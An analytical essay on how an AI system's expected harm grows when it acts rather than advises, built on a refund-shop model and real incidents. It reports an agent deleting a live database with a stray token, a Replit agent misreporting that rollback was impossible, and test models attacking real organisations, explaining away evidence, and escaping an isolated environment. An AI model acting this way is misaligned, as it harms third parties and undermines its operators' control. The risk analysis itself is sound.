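Even when an error is fully corrected, it can cause harm before the correction. Suppose the system wrongly refuses a $40 refund and the shop pays it in full two weeks later. In the meantime, the customer misses a bill and pays a $25 late fee. The shop can make up for that loss by reimbursing the fee, but no payment can make a leaked medical record private again.

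*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven categories of harm by irreversibility, with environmental harm as the least reversible and personal financial harm as the most. This is a sensible rough order, but each category covers very different cases. Physical harm, for instance, includes both a bruise and a death. The shop needs to grade actions instead, and four steps are enough for that.

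| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No external effect | nothing outside the system has changed | a draft refund that the clerk deletes |
| 2. Easily reversible | the shop can undo it alone, at almost no cost, before it affects anyone | a payment in an overnight hold |
| 3. Reversible with difficulty | undoing it takes money, time or another party's help, and may leave some damage | an overpayment that the customer has to return |
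| 4. Irreversible | nobody the shop can rely on could undo the main damage in time | customers' addresses sent to a stranger |

An error at step 1 never takes effect, so it lowers q and does not affect r. Whether an error is at step 2, 3 or 4 depends on how much time has passed. A wrong payment is at step 2 overnight, at step 3 the next morning, and at step 4 if the customer closes the account and disappears. The 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic's study classed as irreversible belong at step 4, whereas most of the shop's losses come from step 3.

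### Calculating the recovered share

Nagaraj and Lee calculate recoverability as a product:

ψ = P(detected in time) × P(repaired | detected in time).

Suppose the shop sends out 20 wrong refunds each month, its staff notice 18 of them in time to act, and 16 of those 18 customers return the money. Then ψ is 18/20 × 16/18, or 80%.

The two factors are linked because a repair is more likely to succeed if it starts early. Suppose staff notice 10 of the 18 errors on the day of payment and recover all 10, but recover only 6 of the other 8, which they notice weeks later. If they noticed all 18 on the day of payment and recovered them at the same rate as the first 10, ψ would rise to 90%, even though the number of errors detected would still be 18 out of 20. A shop that measured the chance of repair once and treated it as fixed would underestimate the value of faster detection.

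ψ is a share of incidents and r is a share of money, so the two can differ, as the first section showed. They are equal if every repair is complete and the chance of repair doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

The general relation is

r = mean(f) + Cov(d, f) / mean(d),

where *d* is the damage from each error and *f* the fraction of it that the shop recovers. The covariance, Cov, is negative when larger losses are harder to recover. Suppose the 16 recovered refunds did $150 of damage each and the other 4 did $400 each. The mean of *f* is 0.8, the covariance is −$40 and the mean damage is $200, so r is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60%. If repairs are partial, the mean of *f* is also lower than ψ. For example, if damage is $200 each time and all 16 customers return three-quarters of it, ψ is 80% and r is 60%.

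Repairs also cost money. If the shop spends $15 of staff time on each of the 18 errors its staff notice, recovering $3,200 costs $270. The shop's final loss is then $1,070 a month. Reporting only the $800 of unrecovered damage would make weak safeguards look cheaper than they are.

### The PocketOS deletion

In 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The incident is a good test of the definition because whether the damage could be undone differed for each party involved. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

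On Friday 24 April, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent later generated an explanation saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

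Railway stored its volume backups in the same volume, so Crane lost access to those too. He restored the newest backup he could use, which was three months old. On Saturday he helped his customers rebuild their more recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as people arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

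In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writes that Railway restored the customer's database with all its data. Deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, ran at once with "no way to undo it". However, Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab says the command only made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

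Press reports conflict mainly because some came out before the recovery and some after it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes months of lost data and a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware first reported that Crane had no way to recover his data beyond the old backup, and later reported that he had it back. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the founder confirmed the recovery.

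Crane had waited about 30 hours when he wrote his post. Upsun, a competing hosting company, says he waited about 30 hours until Railway's chief executive stepped in on Sunday evening, but Friday afternoon to Sunday evening is about two days.

Whether the deletion was irreversible depends on who had to undo it.

| Party | Time | What it could restore |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone using Railway's API | any time | nothing |
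| PocketOS | by Saturday | three-month-old data, plus bookings rebuilt by hand |
| Railway | by about Sunday evening | the whole database |

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so detection was almost immediate. But PocketOS had no chance of fully repairing the damage by itself, so the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of repair was zero.

The data still existed, so the deletion was physically reversible all along. PocketOS had no way of knowing this, and Railway had recently told another customer the opposite. On 13 April, that customer had used the same command on the wrong volume and asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether Railway had any copy. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, without mentioning offsite copies, and the thread ends without a recovery. It is unclear whether Railway could have restored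 that volume too.

A later customer, who had deleted tables inside a database, asked for the same help PocketOS had received. A reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* says the cases are very different, because deleting a volume is an event in Railway's infrastructure and deleting tables is not. A customer who had read only about the PocketOS recovery could easily have expected Railway to recover the tables too.

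Before the deletion, a careful owner should therefore have graded it as irreversible, and the later recovery doesn't make that grade wrong. If PocketOS had thought there was a one-in-four chance that Railway could and would restore everything, the expected share of data recovered would have been 25%, even though the actual share was 100%. The recovery also couldn't undo the disruption to people who had spent Saturday working without records.

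An AI agent's own statements about whether damage can be undone are weak evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the agent had been too pessimistic. The agent at PocketOS made the opposite mistake and was too optimistic before its deletion. A company can learn more by deleting a test database and trying to restore it.

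Railway has since extended the 48-hour grace period to deletions through the API. That moves the same command from step 4 to step 2 for anyone who notices within two days, without any change to the AI model.

### How governments grade reversibility

The European Union, Canada and Singapore all use reversibility to decide how much scrutiny an AI system needs, but they grade different things.

| Text | What it grades | Grades | What depends on the grade |
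|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 7(2) | the outcomes of a type of system | how easily someone can correct or reverse them | whether the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | the impacts of a government decision | four levels | human involvement and other safeguards |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | an agent's actions | no fixed levels | the risk assessment and the need for human approval |

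Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the list of high-risk uses. One criterion is how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed with the technical solutions available. Outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. This prevents a supplier from arguing that a wrongful refusal of welfare benefits is harmless because the office can pay the money later. It also puts an injury that heals in a week in the same category as a permanent one.

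Canada's directive combines reversibility with duration. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are often reversible and brief. Level II impacts are moderate and likely to be reversible and short-term. Level III impacts are high and can be difficult to reverse and ongoing. Level IV impacts are very high, irreversible and perpetual. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The scale is harder to use when severity and irreversibility don't rise together. For example, a decision to permanently delete an unimportant old form has a tiny but irreversible impact, so it fits neither Level I nor Level IV.

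The voluntary framework that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026 comes closest to the shop's problem because it covers individual actions by AI agents. It treats reversibility as one factor in how much harm an agent could do, and it recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. By that standard, every refund would need approval, even though the shop recovers 80% of the money from wrong refunds.

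None of the three specifies who must be able to reverse the outcome, by when, and at what cost. Under any of them, someone assessing the PocketOS agent could have called a deletion reversible because the hosting company had a copy, or irreversible because the customer couldn't access it.

### Is an irreversible loss worse than its size?

The working formula treats an irreversible loss of $800 the same as a loss of $4,000 of which the shop recovers 80%. Srivastava's method would treat them differently, because it grades any irreversible harm as high-consequence, whatever its severity, and applies stricter rules to it. A safeguard doesn't lower the grade, because the grade is based on what could happen if the safeguard failed.

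Taken literally, this rule covers too much. If the refund system sends a customer a confusing email, the customer can't get back the minute spent reading it. The rule needs a minimum severity, or almost every action will get the strictest treatment and reviewers will have less time for the serious ones.

Moral theories give different reasons for treating irreversible harm as special. According to Khan and Prithula, utilitarians give it more weight because its effects last, but that only justifies counting the loss as larger. Theories based on rights or duties give reversibility a minor role, since breaking a promise is wrong even if someone later repairs the damage. Pragmatists object that irreversible harm limits future options, which is a concern beyond the size of the loss. Economists have worked out what those options are worth.

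Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop land that nobody could later return to its natural state. They found that if useful information will arrive later, an irreversible choice has a hidden drawback, because it prevents anyone from acting on that information. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

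Suppose the refund system proposes to delete the shop's archive of old receipts permanently. Deleting it would save $300 a month in storage for the next two months. At the start of the second month, the shop will learn whether a tax inspector wants the receipts. There is a 40% chance that an inspector will want them, in which case the shop will pay a $1,200 fine if they are gone.

| Choice | Expected saving | Expected fine | Net benefit |
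|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $600 | $480 | $120 |
| Never delete | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a month, then decide | $180 | $0 | $180 |

A manager who compares only deleting and keeping will delete the archive and expect to gain $120. Waiting has an expected gain of $180, which is $60 more. The shop gives up $300 in the first month, but there is a 60% chance that the inspector won't want the receipts, in which case the shop can delete them and save $300 in the second month.

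Waiting is valuable only because the shop will get news about the inspector. Without that news, deleting in the second month would save $300 but carry an expected fine of $480, so the shop would keep the archive and gain nothing. The news therefore raises the value of waiting from $0 to $180, an increase economists call the quasi-option value of keeping the archive. The correct net benefit of deleting now is $120 − $180 = −$60.

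If the shop could restore the archive for $50, it would have little reason to wait. It could delete the receipts immediately and save $300, then either save another $300 or pay $50 to get them back. The expected benefit would be $300 + 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $50 = $460.

The argument works without a special penalty for irreversible harm, because all the figures in the example are ordinary expected values. The mistake was to leave out the option of waiting, which is easy to do with the working formula because it calculates the harm from a given policy without listing the alternatives. But if storage cost more than about $343 a month, deleting at once would be better than waiting, even though the shop might regret it.

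Delay can also do irreversible damage. Suppose the old receipts contain card numbers, and there is a 20% chance that a thief will copy them during the first month, before the shop can encrypt them. If a theft would cost $500, the expected cost of waiting rises by $100, and its net benefit falls from $180 to $80, which is less than the $120 from deleting now. Similarly, if an agent could block a stolen account at two in the morning but has to wait until nine for approval, the thief could use the account for another seven hours. Requiring approval for every irreversible action can therefore cause irreversible damage, so the shop should estimate what it could irreversibly lose by waiting as well as by acting.

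### The claim that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee make a stronger claim about irreversible harm. Their Theorem 1.6 gives a condition under which no amount of review or recovery can bring an AI agent's losses within an acceptable limit. The agent then needs a preventive control that makes the harmful action impossible, such as withholding a permission the action requires.

The limit applies to expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes. An episode is one customer session. Catastrophic actions, such as large transfers that nobody can reverse, each cost at least some minimum amount *m*. If *c* is the chance of a catastrophe per episode under the worst scenario considered, then without prevention

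expected shortfall ≥ m × min(1, c/0.01).

In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, *m* is $50,000 and *c* is about 0.0059. Out of 10,000 episodes, the worst 1% are 100 episodes, and about 59 of these involve a catastrophe. Even if the other 41 cost nothing, the average is about 59 × $50,000 ÷ 100, or $29,500. (They get $29,708 with an unrounded *c*.) The limit is $2,500. Most catastrophes in their model cost more than the minimum, and the simulated expected shortfall is about $148,000.

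The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows largely from assumption A3, which states that only prevention, not review, reduces catastrophic losses. If review can't stop an irreversible action, it can't bring the losses from such actions below a limit. The theorem adds a way to calculate how far above the limit they remain.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, which is separate from the model in their proof, review does stop irreversible actions. A reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions they examine but doesn't have time to examine everything. As review increases, the chance of a catastrophe falls from above 1 in 1,000 episodes to about 0.66 in 1,000. At a million episodes a year, that still means about 660 irreversible catastrophes. Spending more on recovery doesn't change this number.

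Nagaraj and Lee mention the assumption behind this contradiction in their abstract, and they list as a limitation that the bound shrinks if review can block some catastrophic actions. They describe the result as a claim about how a particular system's controls are arranged, which developers must defend for each system, rather than as a universal law.

In this example, the limit can't be met even without A3. The worst 1% of a million sessions is 10,000 sessions, and 660 catastrophes at $50,000 each bring their average loss to at least $3,300, above the $2,500 limit. But this result follows from the reviewer's limits in the simulation. In the model used for the proof, a reviewer who blocked about 98% of catastrophes, regardless of size, could bring the expected shortfall down from $148,000 to $2,500 if all other losses were negligible. Two independent reviewers who each blocked 90% would together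 block 99%. These figures are all illustrative, so they don't show whether review would be good enough for any real agent.

"Detection" covers both early catches, which lower q, and late ones, which can only raise r. Stopping a payment before it goes out works equally well whether or not the payment is reversible, but discovering an irreversible payment later leaves r at zero. The part of Nagaraj and Lee's claim that always holds is that nothing done after an irreversible action can undo it. This is true by definition, but it means that a company relying on monitoring should check whether its alerts arrive before or after the action takes effect.

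The 660 catastrophes also support a narrower argument for prevention. Nagaraj and Lee point out that tolerating one irreversible catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 a year at a volume of a million sessions. If even one is unacceptable, a reviewer who misses a small share of the dangerous actions isn't enough. The company has to remove the agent's ability to take the action or make the action reversible, as Railway did with its grace period.

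Preventive controls can fail too. Crane had created a token for managing web domains, not knowing that it could also delete databases, and the agent found it. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens but that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS's agent was not supposed to delete live data, but its permissions didn't prevent it from doing so. Before a company counts an action as impossible, it should attempt that action on a disposable copy, using the agent's own credentials.

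## Why the same error rate can do more harm once outputs become actions

Suppose the shop stops sending the refund system's suggestions to the clerk and lets the system pay customers itself. The model hasn't changed and still gets 2% of refunds wrong, but expected harm may rise anyway.

1. Expected harm is the product N × p × q × s × (1 − r).
2. The error rate, p, stays the same when the system moves from advisory to acting use.
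3. The move raises at least one of the other factors (exposure, take-effect probability, severity or the unrecovered share) and lowers none of them.
4. Expected harm therefore rises.

The conclusion follows by arithmetic, provided that the adviser already did some expected harm. Because the product is an identity, the only things to dispute are whether the error rate stays the same and whether the other factors only increase. The fixed error rate is an assumption, as it is for Srivastava and Sah. It is useful because buyers often see little more than an accuracy score, and the argument shows what can change while that score stays the same.

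Premise 3 is stricter than it has to be. If the take-effect probability rose eightfold and severity fell by half, expected harm would still quadruple with the other factors unchanged. The shop can divide each factor's new value by its old one and multiply the five ratios. Expected harm rises if the result is above 1, and this test also works when the error rate changes.

### How acting changes the other factors

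A clerk who works 160 hours a month has about 58 seconds for each of 10,000 requests, or about 14 seconds for each of 40,000. When the system only advises, the clerk's hours limit how many refunds go out, unless the shop accepts hasty checks or hires more people. A system that issues refunds itself doesn't have this limit, so N can grow as fast as the shop gives it work.

The clerk can also stop a wrong refund before it is issued. Without the clerk's decision, only automatic limits can stop it, and q rises. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international review of AI research, agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

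Severity can rise because an acting system needs wider permissions. A system that suggests refunds only has to read the order, but one that pays them needs credentials that move money, and these often allow more than the task requires, as the PocketOS token did. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies, advises organisations on the security risks of such systems. CISA (2026), a US cyber security agency and one of the five partners, lists privilege escalation among these risks, in which a system gains more access than its operator intended.

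Recovery becomes harder when the effects reach systems that the operator doesn't control, such as a customer's bank account or another company's database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in its own formula:

expected harm = P(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation.

Exposure here means the value at risk, as it does in banking. Action authority is the scope of what the system may change without a person, and propagation is the number of later steps, such as tool calls or work by other agents, before someone catches the failure. Scope has no obvious unit, so the product isn't an amount in dollars, and the formula has no term for how many actions the system takes. But it does include propagation, a cause of low recovery that the shop could overlook. If the system pays a wrong refund, changes the stock record to match and then reorders kettles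 based on that record, the shop has three things to undo.

### The refund system pays customers itself

Now that the clerk no longer limits the pace of refunds, the shop has the system look for customers who are owed money but haven't asked for it, such as those whose parcels came late. The system now decides 40,000 refunds a month and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 800 errors. Automatic limits on the payment server stop a fifth of these, and the shop pays the other 640.

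Each error now does $300 of damage on average, up from $200, because the clerk used to check large amounts most carefully and now nobody does. The 640 errors therefore do $192,000 of damage a month. The shop recovers only half of that, leaving a loss of $96,000, because staff discover most of the errors weeks later and can't pursue 640 customers as patiently as they pursued 20.

| Factor | Advising the clerk | Paying customers | Ratio |
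|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, N | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
| Error rate, p | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Take-effect probability, q | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Severity, s | $200 | $300 | 1.5 |
| Unrecovered share, 1 − r | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Expected monthly harm | $800 | $96,000 | 120 |

The 120-fold rise is 4 × 8 × 1.5 × 2.5. The dollar increase from removing the clerk's check, which raises q, depends on the order of the changes. If q rises first, the loss rises by $5,600, from $800 to $6,400. If q rises last, the loss rises by $84,000, from $12,000 to $96,000. The rise in q multiplies the loss by eight in either order, so ratios are the fairer way to compare the changes.

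To bring the loss back to $800 through accuracy alone, the shop would need an error rate of 0.02 ÷ 120, or about 1 in 6,000, which allows only six or seven errors in 40,000 refunds. A model with a tenth of the current error rate would still lose the shop $9,600 a month, 12 times as much as the adviser does. By the rule for clean tests, confirming the 1-in-6,000 rate would take nearly 18,000 trials without an error.

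Volume accounts for only part of this. Expected harm per refund also rises 30-fold, from 8 cents to $2.40, so even a shop that kept to 10,000 refunds a month would need an error rate of about 1 in 1,500.

### Security tests that reached real organisations

The shop's figures are invented, but security tests in 2026 offer a real contrast. Developers check whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks by having them attack invented companies on a simulated network. In a common format, capture the flag, the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. A successful attack harms nobody if the network is sealed.

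*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude got into the systems of real organisations. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open.

The runs affected three organisations. In four runs, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was public, and then gained access to a security company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, it broke into a third company's application. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by the time of its disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

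The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, an important difference from the other case.

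| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | open by mistake | open on purpose |
| Usual safeguards against cyber misuse | off | off |
| Runs with unauthorised actions | 6 of 141,006 | 10 of 122 |
| Known outcome | unauthorised access to three organisations | no real-world harm found |

In a sealed test, a command aimed at an outside company cannot reach it, so q is zero no matter how often the model sends one. The open connection raised q without changing the model. In September, Anthropic (2026) said it believed that none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

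The open connection let the attacks reach real organisations, but it doesn't explain why the models attempted them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised this view in September, after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had continued their task even when that could do harm. The damage required both the models' conduct, which belongs to p in the working formula, and the open connection, which belongs to q.

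Models can also sometimes escape isolation. Anthropic contrasts its own incidents with one at OpenAI, in which models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and reach the AI platform Hugging Face. With agents that capable, q depends partly on the model, not only on the safeguards.

The outcomes also differed according to whether someone had to approve the action. In AISI's most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. In Anthropic's test, other systems could install the package without anyone's approval. Two cases can't establish how much requiring approval helps. AISI also warns that in several cases human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented a worse result.

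Neither set of tests gives an error rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's July figures work out at about 1 run in 23,500 and AISI's at about 1 in 12. The gap mostly reflects the test conditions and how each organisation chose its runs. The models had instructions to attack something, and their usual safeguards were off. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent events.

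The counts may also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed a January incident, which it found in August. But a wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar or worse severity. AISI (2026) repeated in an October follow-up that its own incident had caused no real-world harm.

Ordinary users would also have had more protection. Anthropic later tested its safeguards and found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, while AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside these tests. Finding out would require counting unauthorised actions in ordinary work with the usual safeguards on.

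### People also act on bad advice

A critic could object that the argument overstates the difference between advice and action. Rabanser and colleagues list both a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without its user's confirmation. A shopkeeper who follows the chatbot's advice may be worse off than someone with an unwanted purchase.

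This is correct, and the formula already allows for it. If the shop's clerk approved every suggestion, q would be 100% and the adviser's errors would cost the shop $8,000 a month. Letting the AI act directly would then lower q to 80%, because the payment server still blocks some errors. Premise 3 would be false, but expected harm would still rise 12-fold because of the other factors.

Advice can also have very high exposure. Suppose a public chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month from small businesses, gets 2% wrong, and 40% of the people who get wrong answers act on them. That makes 400 harmful decisions, compared with 20 wrong refunds from the shop's adviser. No clerk limits the chatbot's pace, because each user decides whether to act on its answer.

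But advice usually leaves more time to stop an error. Some shopkeepers will ask an accountant first, and others will wait weeks before acting. If the city corrects the answer after a week and half of the 400 haven't yet acted, it can prevent up to 200 bad decisions. If the chatbot had filed the paperwork itself, a correction a week later would have prevented none of them. Anyone assessing a system's danger should therefore measure how often and how quickly its errors take effect, regardless of how its supplier describes it.

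### Feedback and self-correction

A system that acts can receive feedback on the results. If the payment server rejects a refund, the system can recheck the order, whereas a system that only advises may never receive any information about what the clerk did with its suggestion. This feedback could lower the error rate or improve recovery, and either would weaken the argument that errors do more harm once outputs become actions.

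Self-correction works only for errors that produce a signal. A customer who gets $30 too little will complain, but one who gets $270 too much will often say nothing. If the system learns from complaints, it will correct its underpayments first and may even drift towards paying too much. It would also have to catch nearly every error to cancel the rise in harm. Catching 90% of the 640 wrong refunds, regardless of size, would still leave $9,600 of harm a month. To get back to $800, the system would have to catch 119 out of every 120.

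Early in 2026, there was good reason to doubt that agents could do this at all. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes research, cited in the International AI Safety Report, in which agents lost track of what they were doing and couldn't recover from simple errors without human help. That no longer describes the strongest agents. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one, Claude tried several ways of registering an account before finding one that worked.

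The evidence is much less encouraging on whether models notice that a task has gone wrong, which is different from overcoming an obstacle to it. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the model from various points in the same record, it usually carried on. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real but never stopped for that reason.

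Newer models did better in a simulated version of such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real systems, but a shop still shouldn't count on an agent to stop itself when the problem is its own misunderstanding.

### Comparing the system with a person

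The argument compares AI that acts with AI that only advises, but a shop may care more about how AI that acts compares with clerks working without AI. Clerks make mistakes too, and replacing them could reduce harm overall.

In the first version of the example, clerks working alone left $1,100 of lasting damage on 10,000 refunds, or 11 cents per refund. The adviser reduced this to 8 cents. The acting system leaves $2.40 per refund, about 22 times as much as the clerks, and would need an error rate of about 1 in 1,100 to match them. Automation is a bad choice here because it removes a careful person.

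Automation can reduce harm in a shop that has no careful clerk to replace. Suppose one exhausted employee pays refunds at night with nobody to check them, gets 6% wrong, and does $300 of damage each time, of which the shop recovers half. The expected harm is 0.06 × $300 × 0.5, or $9 a refund. Replacing the employee with the acting system would cut this by almost three-quarters. The argument's conclusion would still be true, because the same model would do even less harm if it advised a careful clerk.

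Srivastava and Sah can't show this with their formula because it counts only failures of the AI system. It leaves out people's own mistakes, so any move away from automation looks safer than it may be.

To compare the system's error rate fairly with the clerks', a shop needs to use the same requests, definition of an error and audit for both. Payment logs completely record what the system did, but a clerk's mistakes may be noticed only when a customer complains, so a shop that relies on existing records will probably underestimate human error. The shop could instead have the system decide a month's requests without paying them while the clerks work as usual, then ask an auditor to check both sets of decisions without knowing who made them. This comparison would be fair, but it wouldn't show how many of the system's errors would take effect or how much money the shop would get back.

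Letting a system act doesn't remove all human error. People still choose its permissions and connect it to other software, and a mistake in either can affect every later action. Knight Capital's losses began with a technician's omission, and Anthropic's tests were open to the internet because of a misconfiguration that neither the company nor its partner had noticed. Comparing only the clerk's old mistakes with the model's new ones leaves out these mistakes.

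### Delegating only low-stakes work

If operators leave dangerous work to people, severity may fall far enough to offset the rise in the other factors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that an organisation can cut expected harm substantially by narrowing a system's authority, even if the probability of failure stays the same.

Total harm can fall even when outputs become actions, if the system acts only on small refunds. Suppose the shop keeps to its original 10,000 requests and lets the system pay only refunds of up to $30, which make up 6,000 of them. The system gets 120 wrong, and 96 of these go out. Each does $8 of damage, half of which the shop recovers, so the loss is $384. The clerk still decides the other 4,000 requests, which used to account for $700 of the $800 monthly loss, and now has two and a half times as long for each. If the extra time halves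 the number of errors the clerk misses, that loss falls to $350. The total is then $734, less than the shop lost when the clerk reviewed everything.

Many operators do seem to delegate this way, since Anthropic's study of agent autonomy rated most actions as low risk. But a system given a harmless task can still do harm if its permissions extend beyond that task. PocketOS's agent was doing routine work on a test copy when it deleted the live database. Anthropic's models reached real companies from simulated networks containing only fictional ones, a setup Anthropic concedes "may appear to be low-risk".

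A limit on each action isn't enough either. With a cap of $30, a thousand wrong refunds could still cost $30,000, so the shop also needs the payment server to limit the daily total.

### More actions also bring more benefit

Expected harm alone doesn't determine whether the shop should use the acting system, because a system that handles four times as many refunds may also do four times as much good. Suppose the adviser saves the shop 50 cents per request in staff time. That is $5,000 a month, or $4,200 after the $800 loss. Suppose the acting system brings an average benefit of $3 per refund in saved wages and returning customers. That is $120,000 a month, or $24,000 after the $96,000 loss, so the shop gains more from the acting system even though its expected harm is 120 times as high.

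That average doesn't show whether the shop would do better with fewer refunds. Suppose the 10,000 refunds that customers ask for are worth $6 each to the shop, and the 30,000 that the system initiates are worth only $2 each. With an expected harm of $2.40 per refund, each of the extra ones loses the shop 40 cents. If the shop stopped at 10,000, it would gain $60,000 and lose $24,000, for a net gain of $36,000, compared with $24,000 from issuing all 40,000. Benefits often shrink as a system takes on less valuable work, while the harm from each action may stay the same.

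Srivastava and Sah handle the trade-off by adding the costs of automation, oversight and expected loss, and choosing the level of automation with the lowest total. If the costs change smoothly, a little more automation at that level would save as much as it added in expected loss.

Adding up the costs this way treats a dollar lost by one person as equal to a dollar saved by another. The shop keeps the wages it saves, while a customer whom the system wrongly refuses bears the loss. If the shop counts only the losses in its own accounts, it will automate more than it would if it also had to pay for its customers' losses.

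## When the factors move together, and how to decide then

Each factor in the working formula is an average over a particular set of cases. In many organisations, testers estimate the error rate, the finance department estimates what an error would cost, and someone else multiplies the two figures. If errors are most common where they do the most damage, the product underestimates the expected harm.

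Suppose fraudsters attack the refund system in 3% of its sessions, for instance by hiding instructions in a customer's message. In ordinary sessions, the system errs 1% of the time and an error costs $100. Under attack, it errs half the time and an error costs $2,000. For simplicity, assume that every error takes effect and the shop recovers nothing.

| | Ordinary | Under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
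| Sessions | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 97 | 150 | 247 |
| Damage per error | $100 | $2,000 | about $1,254 |
| Total damage | $9,700 | $300,000 | $309,700 |

Averaged over all sessions, the error rate is 2.47%, and the damage an error would do is 0.97 × $100 + 0.03 × $2,000, or $157. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of $3.88 a session. The true mean harm is $309,700 ÷ 10,000, or $30.97 a session, about eight times as much.

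The $157 is the average damage over all sessions, but the formula needs the average over errors. Ordinary sessions make up 97% of the total but produce only 39% of the errors. The average damage over the 247 errors is about $1,254, and 0.0247 × $1,254 gives $30.97 again. If the shop measures severity on the errors, the formula is exact however closely the factors are linked.

The general relation is

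mean(p × s) = mean(p) × mean(s) + Cov(p, s),

where *p* and *s* are the error rate and the damage per error in each session. The covariance here is $27.09, the amount that the simple product leaves out. It can also be negative. Suppose 90% of requests are small, with an error rate of 2% and damage of $20, and the rest are large, with an error rate of 0.5% and damage of $500. Multiplying the averages gives $1.26 a request, but the true mean is $0.61.

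An average that was right last month can be wrong next month. If attacks double to 6% of sessions, the error rate rises to 3.94%. Multiplying that rate by the old average loss of $1,254 per error gives $49.40 a session, but the true mean is $60.94 because attacks now cause a larger share of the errors. The shop should therefore forecast ordinary sessions and attacks separately and add the results.

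### What an attack does to the factors

In banking, wrong-way risk means that a bank's exposure on a loan or contract grows just as the other party becomes less able to pay. Nagaraj and Lee apply the term to AI agents. When an attacker induces harmful actions, suppresses the logs that would reveal them and gains access to more accounts, the probability of harm, the share of it that goes unrecovered and the blast radius all rise together.

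The simulation covers 500,000 episodes, each with 12 steps at which an agent could do harm. An attack occurs in 3% of episodes. It raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, lowers recoverability from 85% to 25% and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one such action rises from about 5% to 91%.

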